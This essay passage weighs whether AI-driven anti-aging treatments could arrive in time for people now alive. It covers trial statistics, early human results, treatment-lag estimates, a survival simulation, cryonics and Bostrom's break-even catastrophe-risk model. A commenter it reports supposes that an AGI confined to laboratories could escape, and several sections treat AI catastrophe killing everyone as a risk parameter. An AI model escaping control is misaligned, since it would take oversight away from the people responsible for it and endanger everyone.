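Even that may be too optimistic. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (2025) finds that in the best-performing countries, life expectancy rose by about 0.46 years with each successive birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born later, it forecasts a pace 37% to 52% slower, depending on the forecasting method. Doubling the future improvement in death rates raised the gain from 0.2 to only 0.32 years per birth year, because so few people now die young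 that preventing more of those deaths adds little to life expectancy.

Under Gompertz's law, with the death rates for American men given earlier, the most common age at death is about 83. To move it to 150, medicine would have to either cut the death rate about 300-fold at every age or halve how fast it rises with age. Curing individual diseases, however many, would not come near a 300-fold cut, so doubling lifespan would almost certainly require treatments that act on aging itself.

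Olshansky's critics make this point against his study, whose title calls radical life extension in this century implausible. De Grey accepts the data but objects that they describe medicine without any breakthrough against aging, so they can't show that a breakthrough is implausible. The biologist Steven Austad, who bet Olshansky in 2000 that someone already alive would reach 150, says the study doesn't change the bet. Olshansky himself calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and wants more research on slowing aging. The demographic evidence therefore undermines Amodei's trend argument but is little help in judging whether AI could find such treatments. The rats and turtles are better evidence on that question, although nobody has yet repeated the rats' gains in people.

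### Testing a treatment for aging

Even if AI designs a drug that slows aging, researchers would still have to prove that it extends life. Generations' *The End of Aging as We Know It* argues that proving a 50% extension of human life would take at least 50 years, because the effect would show only over a whole lifetime. Amodei partly agrees, saying in a footnote that researchers might double the human lifespan within his 5-to-10-year timeline and not yet know it.

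But patients don't need to know exactly how long they will live. They need good evidence that the treatment makes them less likely to die, and a trial in old people could provide that fairly quickly. A standard formula gives the number of deaths a trial must record, if half the participants get the treatment and the trial is to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

**deaths needed ≈ 31 ÷ (natural logarithm of the hazard ratio)²**

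The hazard ratio is the treated group's death rate divided by the untreated group's. For a drug that cuts the death rate by 10%, it is 0.9, and the trial needs about 2,800 deaths to detect the effect. With 10,000 men aged 80, who have a 5.6% chance of dying within a year, that would take about five years. For a treatment that halves the death rate, 65 deaths are enough, and a trial with 1,000 such men would reach that number in about a year and a half.

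A lot therefore depends on whether the treatment reverses aging or only slows it. Reversal is probably harder to achieve, but it is much easier to prove. Making an 80-year-old's body work like a 72-year-old's would halve his risk of death at once, since that risk doubles about every eight years. A drug that stopped aging completely but repaired nothing would leave him with the risk of an 80-year-old, so the benefit would appear only as untreated men grew older. Detecting it would take roughly 4,000 men and five years.

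Such a trial would not detect side effects that take 20 years to appear, and it would be much harder to run in younger people. Men of 50 die at less than a tenth of the rate of men of 80, so the same trial would need about 11,000 50-year-olds. Regulators might well approve a treatment for old people before younger ones.

Amodei puts more hope in biomarkers, measurements such as levels of proteins in the blood that could stand in for survival. He guesses that reliable ones may be the most important thing the field lacks. A good biomarker of aging might show within months whether a treatment worked. But it would also have to predict survival when researchers chose drugs for their effect on it, because an AI searching for molecules that improve the biomarker might find some that change nothing else. Ruling this out requires at least one slow trial showing that people whose biomarker improved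 with treatment also live longer. Later treatments of the same kind could then be tested without such a long trial.

Simulation could remove more of the waiting if it worked. Amodei suggests that AI might build models of cells, animals or people that predict a drug's effects well enough to reduce the number of rounds of clinical testing. But he also lists a lack of data among the things that limit intelligence, and notes that particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them. A model of human aging would need decades of measurements on people, and regulators would want to see it predict the results of real trials before they let it replace any.

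Running trials in parallel needs no new science. If each of 20 candidate treatments has a 10% chance of working, testing them all at once gives an 88% chance of finding at least one that works after one round. Testing them one at a time would take ten rounds on average to find one. The 88% figure holds only if the candidates fail independently. If they all rest on the same mistaken theory of aging, they will all fail.

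### Early results in people

The rentosertib trial is also the best available test of how much biomarkers can show. In this phase 2a trial, a small early test in patients, researchers in China randomly assigned 71 people with the lung disease to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks (*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, 2026). *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2026) reports that the amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters in the highest-dose group and fell by 20.3 milliliters in the placebo group.

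With only about 18 people in each group, these averages could easily change in a larger trial. The scoping review describes the drug as safe and tolerable, but that sounds too reassuring given the details Griffin (2026) reports in *The Arising*, a physician's newsletter. Seven participants stopped treatment because of liver problems. Three people on the highest dose went to the hospital when their disease suddenly got worse, compared with none on placebo.

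A later analysis of the same patients' blood, published in September 2026, used six statistical models that estimate biological age from proteins. All six gave lower ages for the treated groups. As Griffin explains, this is weak evidence that the treatment slows aging, because a serious disease can change the same proteins. Treating the disease could therefore lower these estimates without slowing aging. A trial in healthy old people would better separate the two explanations. Insilico leaders and employees also co-wrote the analysis.

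Drugs that do well in early trials often fail in later ones. According to *Beyond attenuation* (2026), ziritaxestat, another drug for the same disease, also did well in a phase 2a trial. Its makers then ran two large phase 3 trials, which an independent committee stopped in 2021 because the drug did not slow the loss of lung capacity over 52 weeks. More patients died on the drug than on the placebo. AI had a much larger part in designing rentosertib than in designing ziritaxestat, but rentosertib still has to succeed in large phase 3 trials.

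The most direct attempt to reverse aging in people is partial cellular reprogramming. Shinya Yamanaka shared a Nobel Prize in 2012 for using four genes to turn adult cells into embryo-like cells. Doing that inside a living body could cause tumors and make cells lose their specialized functions. Partial reprogramming switches on some of the genes for a limited time, in the hope of restoring youthful features to old cells while preserving those functions. In 2020, David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard and its collaborators used three of the genes to reverse vision loss in old mice and in mice with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve.

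Life Biosciences, a company Sinclair co-founded, is now testing the method in people under the name ER-100. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) describes a trial of up to 12 people with glaucoma, and eventually some with another disease of the optic nerve. A virus carries the three genes into nerve cells in the eye. The genes switch on only while the patient takes an antibiotic, so doctors can stop the treatment if something goes wrong. The first patient, a man in his early 70s, had his injection in April 2026, according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026). Going from mice to a first patient took more than five years.

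In October the company reported that the treatment appeared safe in the first three patients and that two of them had early signs of better vision (Park, 2026, *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*). An independent safety committee then allowed the company to triple the dose for the next group, according to the Chinese outlet Red Star News.

Three patients are too few to distinguish a real improvement from normal variation in vision tests. The result matters mainly because nothing went badly wrong. Matt Kaeberlein, who studies aging, told Ledford that the method has a big upside but also a high potential for catastrophic side effects, which makes the eye a sensible place to start. The company's chief scientific officer said it was working on "one age-related disease at a time" and was not yet aiming to rejuvenate the whole body. At that pace, reprogramming would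 need a long series of trials before it reached the organs that matter most for survival.

### How long the lag could be

Any estimate of the treatment lag must start with the gap between AGI and AI that can outdo the best biologists. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates a similar gap, from AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs to AI that is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than one year, a 50% chance of less than four and a 75% chance of less than ten.

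He is much less certain about when AI with its own laboratories and factories could produce a century's worth of technology in a year. He gives a 25% chance that this comes within two years of AGI, 50% within ten and 75% within fifty. Amodei doubts that biology could ever move that fast, so an estimate of the lag should not depend on that pace.

The next table uses Alexander's three figures for the first stage. The other figures are judgments based on the evidence above.

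| Stage | Short lag | Middle lag | Long lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AGI to AI that outdoes the best biologists | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| Research and animal tests | 1 year | 3 years | 6 years |
| Human trials and approval | 2 years | 5 years | 16 years |
| Manufacture and access | 1 year | 3 years | 8 years |
| Total | 5 years | 15 years | 40 years |

The short lag requires a treatment that works at the first attempt, reverses aging strongly enough to show clear results within a year or two, and can be manufactured almost immediately. This is possible, but a delay at any stage would rule out the short lag. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 65% chance of widely available treatments within five years of AGI, in effect treating the short lag as the most likely one. That looks too confident, unless they were imagining an AGI that already surpassed the best biologists.

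In the middle case, the first group of parallel candidates succeeds, and its trials go faster than rentosertib's, which had begun by 2024 and may run until late 2029. The long case allows for two full eight-year rounds, because the first generation of treatments fails or turns out to be unsafe. A third round would push the total to nearly 50 years, so the long case is not the worst case.

The last stage depends heavily on what the treatment is. Factories could make a pill for billions of people much faster than doctors could inject gene therapies into one organ after another. Amodei is optimistic about this stage because medicines usually reach patients once they are developed. Alexander notes that personal computers took about 20 years to spread through most workplaces after they became useful there, though he expects AI to spread faster. Some patients would also wait much longer than others.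 In 2014, women in the top 1% of American earners could expect to live 10 years longer than those in the bottom 1%, and for men the gap was almost 15 years. These gaps have many causes besides medical care, but they make it unlikely that everyone would get a treatment for aging at the same time.

The probability that nobody ever solves aging needs a separate estimate from the lag between AGI and treatments. Including it in the lag would make the average lag infinite, and a person who will get a treatment in 40 years is in a different position from one who never will. The comparison with turtles shows that an animal can live a long time, but not that doctors can give long life to someone who is already old. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), co-written by a cancer cell biologist, expresses doubt that reprogramming or any other prominent proposal could let people live as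 long as they like, because changing aging in a body as complex as ours would cause serious side effects.

On the other hand, for the answer to be "never", superintelligence would have to keep failing indefinitely at a problem that no known law of nature makes impossible. The 20% chance of "never" used in the example of the 50-year-old man is a reasonable central estimate, and anything from 10% to 40% is defensible. The higher end suits people who count only a complete end to aging, because treatments could well fall short of that, for example by adding 10 or 20 healthy years and then reaching a limit.

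## One person's chance of living to benefit

The example of the 50-year-old man allowed only two dates for AGI. A better estimate would weight every possible date by its probability. *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, the 2023 simulation behind the chain of stages, does this by running one person's future many times with random dates and counting how many runs end each way.

### The 2023 simulation

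Each run moves forward one year at a time. It draws a date for AGI from a curve that the writer fitted to Metaculus forecasts, with a median of 2034. Until that date, the person faces the yearly risk of death in an official US life table for men. AGI then kills people with a probability that depends on when it arrives and levels out at 2% for late dates. If the person survives, there is an 80% chance that someone eventually solves aging. To benefit, the person must also stay alive through a random treatment lag that averages five years. Half the lags are shorter than three and a half years, and 5% are longer than 15.

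These are the results for the writer, who was born in 2001:

| How the run ends | Chance |
|---|---|
| Dies before AGI | 10% |
| Dies from AGI | 35% |
| Survives AGI, but nobody ever solves aging | 11% |
| Survives AGI, but dies during the treatment lag | 1% |
| Lives to see aging solved | 43% |

The writer is alive when AGI arrives in 90% of runs and dies from it in 35%, which implies an average catastrophe risk of about 39%. The treatments eventually come in 44% of runs, and the lag rarely matters, since the writer misses them in only 1% of all runs. When the writer varied the year of birth, dying from AGI and living to see an end to aging were the two most likely outcomes for anyone born after about 1970.

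A second run used assumptions the writer considered more conventional. The risk of catastrophe is 15% if AGI arrives in 2023 and shrinks by about 7% of its value with each year of delay, reaching 1% by 2060. The median date for AGI is 2056, which was 33 years away, compared with 11 years for the first run's 2034. The post describes this wait as twice as long in one place and three times as long in another, and the dates fit three times. In this run, most people either die before AGI or live to see aging solved, and only 1% to 4% die from AGI.

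Several inputs are now out of date. Any run that put AGI between 2023 and today has turned out wrong. By July 2026, Metaculus forecasters had moved their estimate to November 2030, while the expert panel's answers imply a median of about 2057, so the choice between these forecasts now matters more than updating either one. The catastrophe curves also start in 2023. Reusing the milder one today would assume that the risk has already fallen from 15% to about 12%, a decline that the writer assumed in advance and nobody has measured.

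The writer applied men's death rates to everyone because women's are "very similar". This approximation works for young people but not for old ones. At 2024 death rates, a 70-year-old man has a 28% chance of reaching 90 and a 70-year-old woman 38%, according to Arias and colleagues.

The writer guessed the 80% chance of a cure "without much thinking about it". The remaining 20% was mainly for worlds in which people decide to replace living humans with something they value more, or in which a later disaster kills everyone. A commenter on *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* at LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, thought even this too optimistic, and put the chance that those who choose the AI's values oppose immortality at more than 20% by itself. These risks are separate from the difficulty of the biology, which was the main reason given earlier for a 20% chance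 that nobody ever solves aging. Accepting both reasons lowers the chance of a cure to 64% (80% of 80%) and the writer's chance of benefiting from 43% to about 34%.

The sharpest objection was to the five-year lag. One commenter called it "an extremely wild claim" because researchers have barely managed to slow aging even in parts of the body, and because experiments on aging have to wait for people to age. The point about experiments is overstated, since a trial of a treatment that reversed aging could show results in old people within about a year and a half. But five years is still at the short end of the plausible range, and the middle estimate above was 15 years.

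This matters more for older people. If AGI arrives in 2034, a man born in 2001 has, at current death rates, a 99% chance of surviving a five-year lag and a 95% chance of surviving a 15-year lag. For a man born in 1956, who would be 78, the chances are 75% and 19%. The simulation's results for its young writer would therefore hold even if the lag were much longer, but its results for older people would not.

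Another commenter thought the danger from AGI might be spread over many years rather than concentrated in a single moment. Governments might confine AGI to laboratories for 20 or 30 years, during which it would cure nothing and could still escape. Others replied that regulation alone could not keep it there for that long. In the simulation, such a period would be a very long lag with an added risk of death each year.

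The writer also used the model to estimate a person's chance of reaching age 1,000. In the model, someone born around 1990 has a 40% chance of getting the option to live indefinitely. The writer guessed that 60% of people would take it, which gives 24%. This leaves out accidents, violence and other remaining causes of death. Even at the death rate of a 20-year-old American, only about half of people would survive another 1,000 years, so 12% would be closer.

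### How age and date combine

One can answer the same question for any age from a life table, without a simulation. For example, dividing the number of people who survive to 90 by the number who survive to 70 gives a 70-year-old's chance of living another 20 years. The table below uses the 2024 figures from Arias and colleagues, extended beyond age 100 with those of the Social Security Administration. In the last three columns, each chance of being alive is multiplied by 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) to account for an assumed 20% risk of catastrophe and 80% chance of a cure. The dates are when treatments reach patients, so they already include the lag.

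| Age now | Alive in 10 years | Alive in 20 years | Alive in 35 years | Benefits if treatments come in 10 years | In 20 years | In 35 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 98% | 96% | 86% | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| 50 | 94% | 83% | 47% | 60% | 53% | 30% |
| 70 | 76% | 33% | 0.2% | 48% | 21% | 0.1% |
| 85 | 23% | 0.4% | 0% | 15% | 0.3% | 0% |

The date has little effect on the 30-year-old's chance of benefiting, which falls from 63% to 55% if the wait is 35 years instead of 10. The same change halves the 50-year-old's chance and almost eliminates the 70-year-old's, while even a 20-year wait is too long for the 85-year-old.

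Catastrophe risk, by contrast, cuts the chance of living to benefit by the same proportion at every age. Raising the risk from 20% to 50% reduces each figure by three-eighths. With treatments in 10 years, the 30-year-old's chance drops from 63% to 39%, the 70-year-old's from 48% to 30% and the 85-year-old's from 15% to 9%. Lowering the chance of a cure also reduces the figures by the same proportion at every age.

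For the 30-year-old, delaying the treatments from 10 years away to 35 lowers the chance of living to benefit by as much as raising catastrophe risk from 20% to 30%. For the 50-year-old, the same delay lowers it by as much as raising the risk from 20% to about 60%.

Nobody knows when treatments will arrive, so a person's overall chance is an average across the columns. If the three dates are equally likely, the 30-year-old has a 60% chance of benefiting and the 70-year-old 23%. About 70% of the older person's chance comes from the earliest date. The probability of treatments within about 10 years therefore matters more to a 70-year-old than the median forecast does, and two forecasters with the same median could give this person very different odds.

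Survival also varies widely between groups. At 2024 death rates, a non-Hispanic Black man of 50 has a 30% chance of being alive in 35 years, and a non-Hispanic Asian woman of the same age has a 72% chance. With the same 64% multiplier, their chances of benefiting would be 19% and 46%, even if both got the treatment on the day it came out. Individual health matters too, and the average row would be too optimistic for someone of 70 with heart failure.

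### Health, accidents and the value of a life

Some people have concluded from such numbers that they should take fewer risks. *Prudential implications of the Most Important Century hypothesis* considers what a self-interested young person should do if AI may bring immortality within 50 to 100 years. It puts avoiding sudden death, for example in a car crash, ahead of healthy eating, because someone who dies slowly might have time to arrange for brain preservation. But it notes that a healthy lifestyle prevents some sudden deaths, such as those from heart attacks.

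This ranking depends on brain preservation working fairly often. If it worked only one time in 20, nearly all slow deaths would be as final as sudden ones. The better reason for a young person to worry about accidents is that they cause a large share of deaths at that age.

The write-up of the 2023 simulation includes a guess that living healthily and avoiding danger could raise the chance of reaching AGI by about one percentage point. That is about right for the young. If treatments came in 20 years, a 30-year-old who halved their risk of dying each year would raise their chance of benefiting from 61% to just under 63%. For a 70-year-old, the same change would raise it from 21% to 37%. Halving the risk gives someone the death rate of people about eight years younger, which some healthy 70-year-olds already have. Good health therefore improves older people's chances much more, as long as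 treatments arrive soon enough for it to make a difference.

How careful a person should be also depends on how long the extra life would last. In the LessWrong discussion, the simulation's writer measured danger in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death. A day of skiing carries about one micromort of risk. The writer reasoned that someone who expects to live a million years after AGI would lose about a year of expected life per day of skiing, and did not value skiing that highly.

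This result depends almost entirely on the million-year figure. If we use the 1,400 years from the timing models and the writer's 43% chance of benefiting, a day of skiing reduces expected future life by about five hours. It also shortens a 25-year-old's ordinary life expectancy by about half an hour. Many people would accept these losses for an enjoyable day of skiing.

Zerner (2021), in *How much should we value life?*, used the same idea to estimate the dollar value of a life. He gave a 30-year-old a 90% chance of living until superintelligence, a 60% chance that the result would be good, and 100,000 more years of life if it was. That makes 54,000 expected years, worth $27 billion at $500,000 a year, compared with the usual figure of about $10 million for a life. With deliberately pessimistic inputs of 10% for each probability, 10,000 years and $1 million a year, he still got $100 million.

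His inputs are weak. He reached the 90% partly by assuming that life expectancy would rise to 150 before superintelligence arrived. The 60% comes from Müller and Bostrom's poll, in which the average answers were 52% for a good outcome and 31% for a bad one. He picked 100,000 years because it seemed conservative compared with a million years or infinity. With the simulation's 43% and 1,400 years, the expectation would be about 600 years, or 11 times what a 25-year-old can expect now.

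Dollar values also lose their meaning at this scale. Zerner estimated that the risk of dying while driving costs a person about $250 a year if a life is worth $10 million. At $27 billion, the same risk would cost $675,000 a year. Almost nobody could pay that to avoid it, so the figure can't describe how much anyone would give up for safety. It does support the weaker conclusion that people who expect a good chance of a much longer life should take somewhat fewer risks than others their age.

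People can also remain unpersuaded by expected values they calculate themselves. *Mourning a life without AI* describes a button with a 60% chance of killing the person who presses it and a 15% chance of sending them to a utopia for billions of years. The essayist accepts that pressing it has a hugely positive expected value but would still be very scared to press it. A commenter on *Prudential implications of the Most Important Century hypothesis* once cut out refined carbohydrates and exercised more because of the prospect of near-endless life, mainly to protect the brain. Some years later, the commenter cared much less about personal survival, having come to feel about as much compassion for other people as for their own future self.

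A 25-year-old who hopes to get the treatments still has enough reason to keep a pension. Even with the simulation's fairly early AGI dates, there is a 22% chance that the person lives and dies without ever getting them. Some commenters in an online discussion of brain preservation argued, however, that short timelines and a high catastrophe risk make saving for retirement less worthwhile, so it makes sense to spend more now.

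### Brain preservation

Cryonics, or brain preservation, is an attempt to survive even if treatments arrive too late. After a person's legal death, technicians preserve the brain, and sometimes the whole body, in the hope that future technology can revive the person. One method uses chemicals to limit ice formation as the tissue cools. Another uses aldehydes, which lock proteins in place. Organizations have preserved several hundred people so far but have revived none of them.

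The method can work only if the preserved brain still holds what made the person who they were. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, asked 334 US doctors about a patient whose preservation began within minutes of cardiac arrest and left the brain's structure intact. The median doctor gave a 25.5% chance that enough information remained to make revival possible, even in the distant future. *What are memories made of?* (2025), an earlier survey of 312 neuroscientists by the same team, found a median estimate of 41% for the chance that a well-preserved brain would retain at least some readable long-term memories. The neuroscientists' answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few of them gave an estimate near the median.

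Both surveys probably overstate the chances of success for the procedure people can buy today. Fewer than one in ten of the neuroscientists the team reached responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. The researchers' affiliations include the European Biostasis Foundation, which works on preservation. Above all, both surveys asked about ideal conditions. Preservation can now begin only after a doctor declares death, and clots and delay can damage the brain before it begins. The person then needs decades of safe storage and someone willing and able to revive them. The median neuroscientist expected the first reproduction of a human brain in a computer, one possible route to revival, around 2125.

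Laboratory work has made the idea a little more plausible. *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (2026) reports near-normal electrical activity in mouse tissue from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, after researchers cooled it into a glass-like state and rewarmed it. This shows that some brain tissue can work again after its activity has stopped completely, but not that a memory survived or that the method would work on a whole human brain after death.

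Whether cryonics is worth its price depends on when aging ends. Randall, in *Martin Randall's Shortform*, suggested that short timelines and a high catastrophe risk should have made cryonics less popular among people who believe in both. A commenter tested this for a 30-year-old with a program that assumes a 5% chance of revival:

| Longevity escape velocity reached in | When a 30-year-old should sign up | Value of signing up |
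|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Never | Negative |
| 2040 | In 11 to 15 years | Under $10,000 |
| 2050 | Now, or ideally in 13 years | Up to about $45,000 |

Cryonics works like insurance against treatments arriving too late. If they arrive soon, a 30-year-old will almost certainly live to get them and won't need cryonics. *Cryonics Cost-Benefit Analysis*, an earlier calculation, found that signing up at age 20 was worth $18 million on average, because a few simulated people gained enormously. Most paid and got nothing, so the median result was a loss of $100,000.

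Someone who is about to die and be cryonically preserved benefits if AGI comes soon, because their brain then spends less time in storage, where a bankruptcy or a war could destroy it. Suppose treatments come in 20 years, the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and a preserved person has a 5% chance of revival if humanity survives. Cryonics would then add about 4 percentage points to an 85-year-old's chance of benefiting, which is otherwise 0.3%. It would add about 3 points for a 70-year-old and only 0.2 for a 30-year-old. Cryonics offers no protection against an AI catastrophe, which would destroy preserved people along with everyone else.

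Some people see cryonics as an answer to the argument for haste, because the dying could be preserved until safer AI arrives. *Planning for Preservation in the Age of AI* (2026) makes this case and calls preservation a more wholesome alternative to racing. Nectome, a company that sells preservation, paid for the essay. The argument would be strong if preservation were reliable. But if the people who die waiting would otherwise have had an 80% chance of a cure, a 5% chance of revival makes up for only about a sixteenth of what they lose through the delay. Revival would have to be as likely as the cure to make up for all of it.

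### Working on safety or hurrying AI along

A person can also try to improve the odds for everyone. The 2023 post recommends safety work or healthy living over speeding AI up, even to most selfish people, but by its own numbers healthy living helps a selfish person far more. The writer estimated that one person working on AI safety could lower the chance of everyone dying, including the worker, by at least a few "microdooms", or millionths. A healthy lifestyle is worth one percentage point, or 10,000 millionths. The case for safety work therefore rests on its benefit to others, since each microdoom averted saves, in expectation, about 8,000 of the people now alive.

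The claim about acceleration also depends on which catastrophe curve is right. In the simulation's main run, the risk averages about 39% and eventually falls to 2%, so young people have a lot to gain from waiting. In the milder run, AGI at the median date of 2056 carries a risk of about 1.3%, and waiting another year lowers it by only about 0.1 percentage points. A 30-year-old man has a 0.2% chance of dying from ordinary causes in a year, so he would be slightly better off if AGI came a year sooner, and an older man would gain more. By the post's numbers, selfish people therefore have reason to oppose acceleration only while the risk is high and falling fast.

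*Saying the quiet part out loud* (2023) openly takes the selfish position that AGI should arrive at the last possible moment before the writer and the writer's family would die. That would give safety research as much time as possible without their dying first. The post says this view seems almost taboo and suggests that some people who oppose a pause in AI development hold it privately. It also points out that people of different ages have different deadlines, so choosing a date would mean deciding who dies too early to benefit, and nobody could fairly compensate those people.

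The first reply was that AGI already looked close enough for safety work to improve a person's odds more than speed would. The writer answered that the growing movement for a pause might delay AI for much longer, as happened with nuclear power. One commenter argued that if cryonics offers a 10% chance of immortality and AI offers 20%, a selfish person should prefer AI. Another replied that AI will probably come anyway, so cryonics should be compared with how much *acceleration* would raise the 20%. This comparison is better, and it makes the selfish case for acceleration much weaker. A person who signs up for cryonics or stops smoking gets the whole benefit, but one person can move the date of AGI only slightly, if at all.

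## How much catastrophe risk longer lives could justify

Governments and AI companies can move the date of AGI a good deal, though one person barely can. To decide whether they should, they would need to know how much catastrophe risk the extra years of life would justify. Bostrom begins with the simplest way to estimate this, which is to suppose that the only options are launching superintelligence now or never launching it.

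### The launch-now-or-never model

In this model, people have an average of 40 years left if nobody launches superintelligence. If someone does, everyone dies immediately with probability x. Otherwise people live another 1,400 years on average. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 shows that the chance of survival has to be above 2.9%, so x has to be below 97.1%. The same reasoning works for any pair of values:

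**break-even risk = 1 − (value of remaining life without AI ÷ value of remaining life after a successful launch)**

If success added only 20 years, people would have 60 years left instead of 40, so the break-even risk would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33%. Bostrom suggests the gain might be this small if AI improved medicine but did not solve aging.

He gets the 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. This is crude, but a better estimate would hardly change the result. With 50 years left instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 96%.

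Bostrom gets 1,400 years by assuming that everyone keeps the annual risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old. He puts this risk at between 0.05% and 0.08%, which would give a life expectancy of 1,250 to 2,000 years. He considers 1,400 conservative, because most deaths at that age have external causes such as accidents, which superintelligence might also prevent. He also leaves out more exotic possibilities, such as copying a person's mind into a computer and keeping backups.

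The blogger thezvi, in *AI #156 Part 2*, calls the 1,400-year figure a serious error, arguing that the death rate of today's 20-year-olds makes no sense as a guide to life after superintelligence. A LessWrong commenter objected that a million or a billion years would have been just as defensible. Bostrom replied there that he had picked 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily" to show that life expectancy can rise even at quite high levels of risk.

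Once aging stops, the exact length of life has little effect on the break-even risk. Living a million years would only raise it from 97% to almost 100%. Whether AI stops aging matters far more, since the break-even risk would be 33% if AI only added 20 years.

### Surgery and Russian roulette

Several writers have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is misleading because people will still die if they refuse to build superintelligence, whereas someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe.

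This is why he prefers the comparison with a heart patient. Without bypass surgery, the patient can expect to live only several more months. The operation carries a much higher risk of dying that day, but if it succeeds, the patient can expect many years of better health.

In the model, success makes remaining life 35 times as long. A patient with six months left who could live another 17 and a half years after an operation would face the same ratio, and would also break even at a 97% risk of dying in surgery. Many people would accept a very dangerous operation in that situation, which is why the comparison is persuasive.

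However, the average person has decades left, not months, so there is far more time to look for a safer way to launch. The patient also agrees to the operation and is the only one it can kill, while a failed launch would kill everyone, including those who objected. Haggstrom criticizes the paper for not discussing consent, and thinks developers should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they launch.

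Bostrom answered a similar complaint on LessWrong by saying that one can analyze the trade-offs without taking a position on who should decide. That is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but a launch that most people oppose still lacks the consent that a patient gives when choosing an operation.

### When distant years count for less

The 97% figure is based on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. Bostrom also considers a discount rate of 3% a year, which represents only impatience, because the model already accounts for the chance of dying before a benefit arrives. At 3%, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as a year now, and one a century away about 5% as much.

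With a constant hazard, the discounted value of the rest of a person's life has a simple form:

**discounted years = 1 ÷ (mortality hazard + discount rate)**

An average of 40 years left corresponds to a hazard of 1 ÷ 40, or 2.5% a year, and 1,400 years to a hazard of 0.0714%. The values are then:

- without AI: 1 ÷ (0.025 + 0.03) = 18.2 years
- after a successful launch: 1 ÷ (0.000714 + 0.03) = 32.6 years

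The break-even risk is 1 − 18.2 ÷ 32.6, or 44%. Discounting reduces the value of the long life from 35 times that of the ordinary one to 1.8 times. At a discount rate of 1.5% the break-even risk is 61%, and at 5% it is 32%.

| Average years left after a successful launch | Break-even risk, no discounting | Break-even risk at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 15% |
| 100 | 60% | 27% |
| 200 | 80% | 36% |
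| 1,400 | 97% | 44% |
| No limit | 100% | 45% |

At a 3% discount rate, even an endless life would be worth only 33.3 years, and nearly all of that value would come from the first century, so the dispute over the 1,400-year figure no longer matters.

Discounting also makes the comparison with surgery much weaker. The heart patient would gain years that are fairly close, so at the same discount rate the break-even risk is still about 96% for the operation, compared with 44% for humanity. Someone who discounts at this rate can therefore be right to accept a very dangerous operation and to reject a launch at the same odds.

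The 44% is probably somewhat too high even for people who accept the 3% rate. It assumes a constant hazard of 2.5% a year, which implies far more early deaths than the actual death rate of about 0.75% a year (170,000 deaths a day among 8.3 billion people). Without discounting, this doesn't affect the result because only the average remaining lifetime matters, but with discounting, the extra early deaths lower the value of life without AI and make a launch look better. If remaining lifetimes were spread evenly between 0 and 80 years, which is closer to reality and has the same average, the break-even risk would be 36%.

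Whether to discount future years of life at all is a value judgment, so the model can't be used to decide it. At a 3% annual rate, a 20-year-old values a year of life at 67 about a quarter as much as a year now. Some people do behave that way, but many of them regret it when they reach 67.

### Better years and diminishing returns

Bostrom expects life after a successful launch to be better as well as longer, so he weights each year by its quality to get quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). If later life is twice as good as life now, the 32.6 discounted years become 65.1, and the break-even risk rises from 44% to 72% (1 − 18.2 ÷ 65.1). If it is ten times as good, the break-even risk is 94%.

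Nobody has measured how good life with superintelligence would be, so the doubling is an assumption. Health economists normally use a scale on which 1 is full health, so a life that now scores above 0.5 could not become twice as good. Bostrom evidently has in mind improvements well beyond health, such as great wealth and abilities people have never had.

Those improvements could justify a lot of risk without any cure for aging. If the launch immediately made life twice as good without extending it, the break-even risk would be 50% at any discount rate, so most of the 72% does not depend on longer lives. The figures without the quality weight are the relevant ones for judging what a cure for aging is worth. Economists have a similar problem separating the two benefits when they model planners that value both consumption and survival.

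The model's last adjustment allows for extra years becoming less valuable the more of them a person has. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining life and tails kills them at once, even with an added $10,000 for heads. If every year were equally valuable, they should accept it, because the flip doesn't change their expected remaining life and the $10,000 makes it better than declining.

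He uses a standard formula from economics:

**value = QALYs^(1 − curvature)**

(The full formula also divides by a constant, which cancels out here.) With a curvature of zero, every QALY counts equally, and the higher the curvature, the less each additional QALY counts. Studies in health economics usually find exponents between 0.65 and 0.85, so Bostrom takes 0.74 as a middle value, which means a curvature of 0.26.

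The 18.2 QALYs without AI are then worth 18.2^0.74, or 8.6, and the 65.1 QALYs after a successful launch are worth 22.0. The break-even risk is 1 − 8.6 ÷ 22.0, or 61%. It is 66% with an exponent of 0.85 and 56% with an exponent of 0.65. An alternative formula that Bostrom uses as a check gives 69%.

| Assumptions | Value without AI | Value after success | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
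| 3% discount rate | 18.2 | 32.6 | 44% |
| Also, later life is twice as good | 18.2 | 65.1 | 72% |
| Also, extra QALYs count for less | 8.6 | 22.0 | 61% |

Bostrom reports the 97%, and the other three percentages follow from his formulas and agree with his tables. If AI is not getting safer, then under the discounted model it is best to launch at a risk of 20% and never to launch at 50%. With the other two adjustments, the dividing line is between 50% and 80%.

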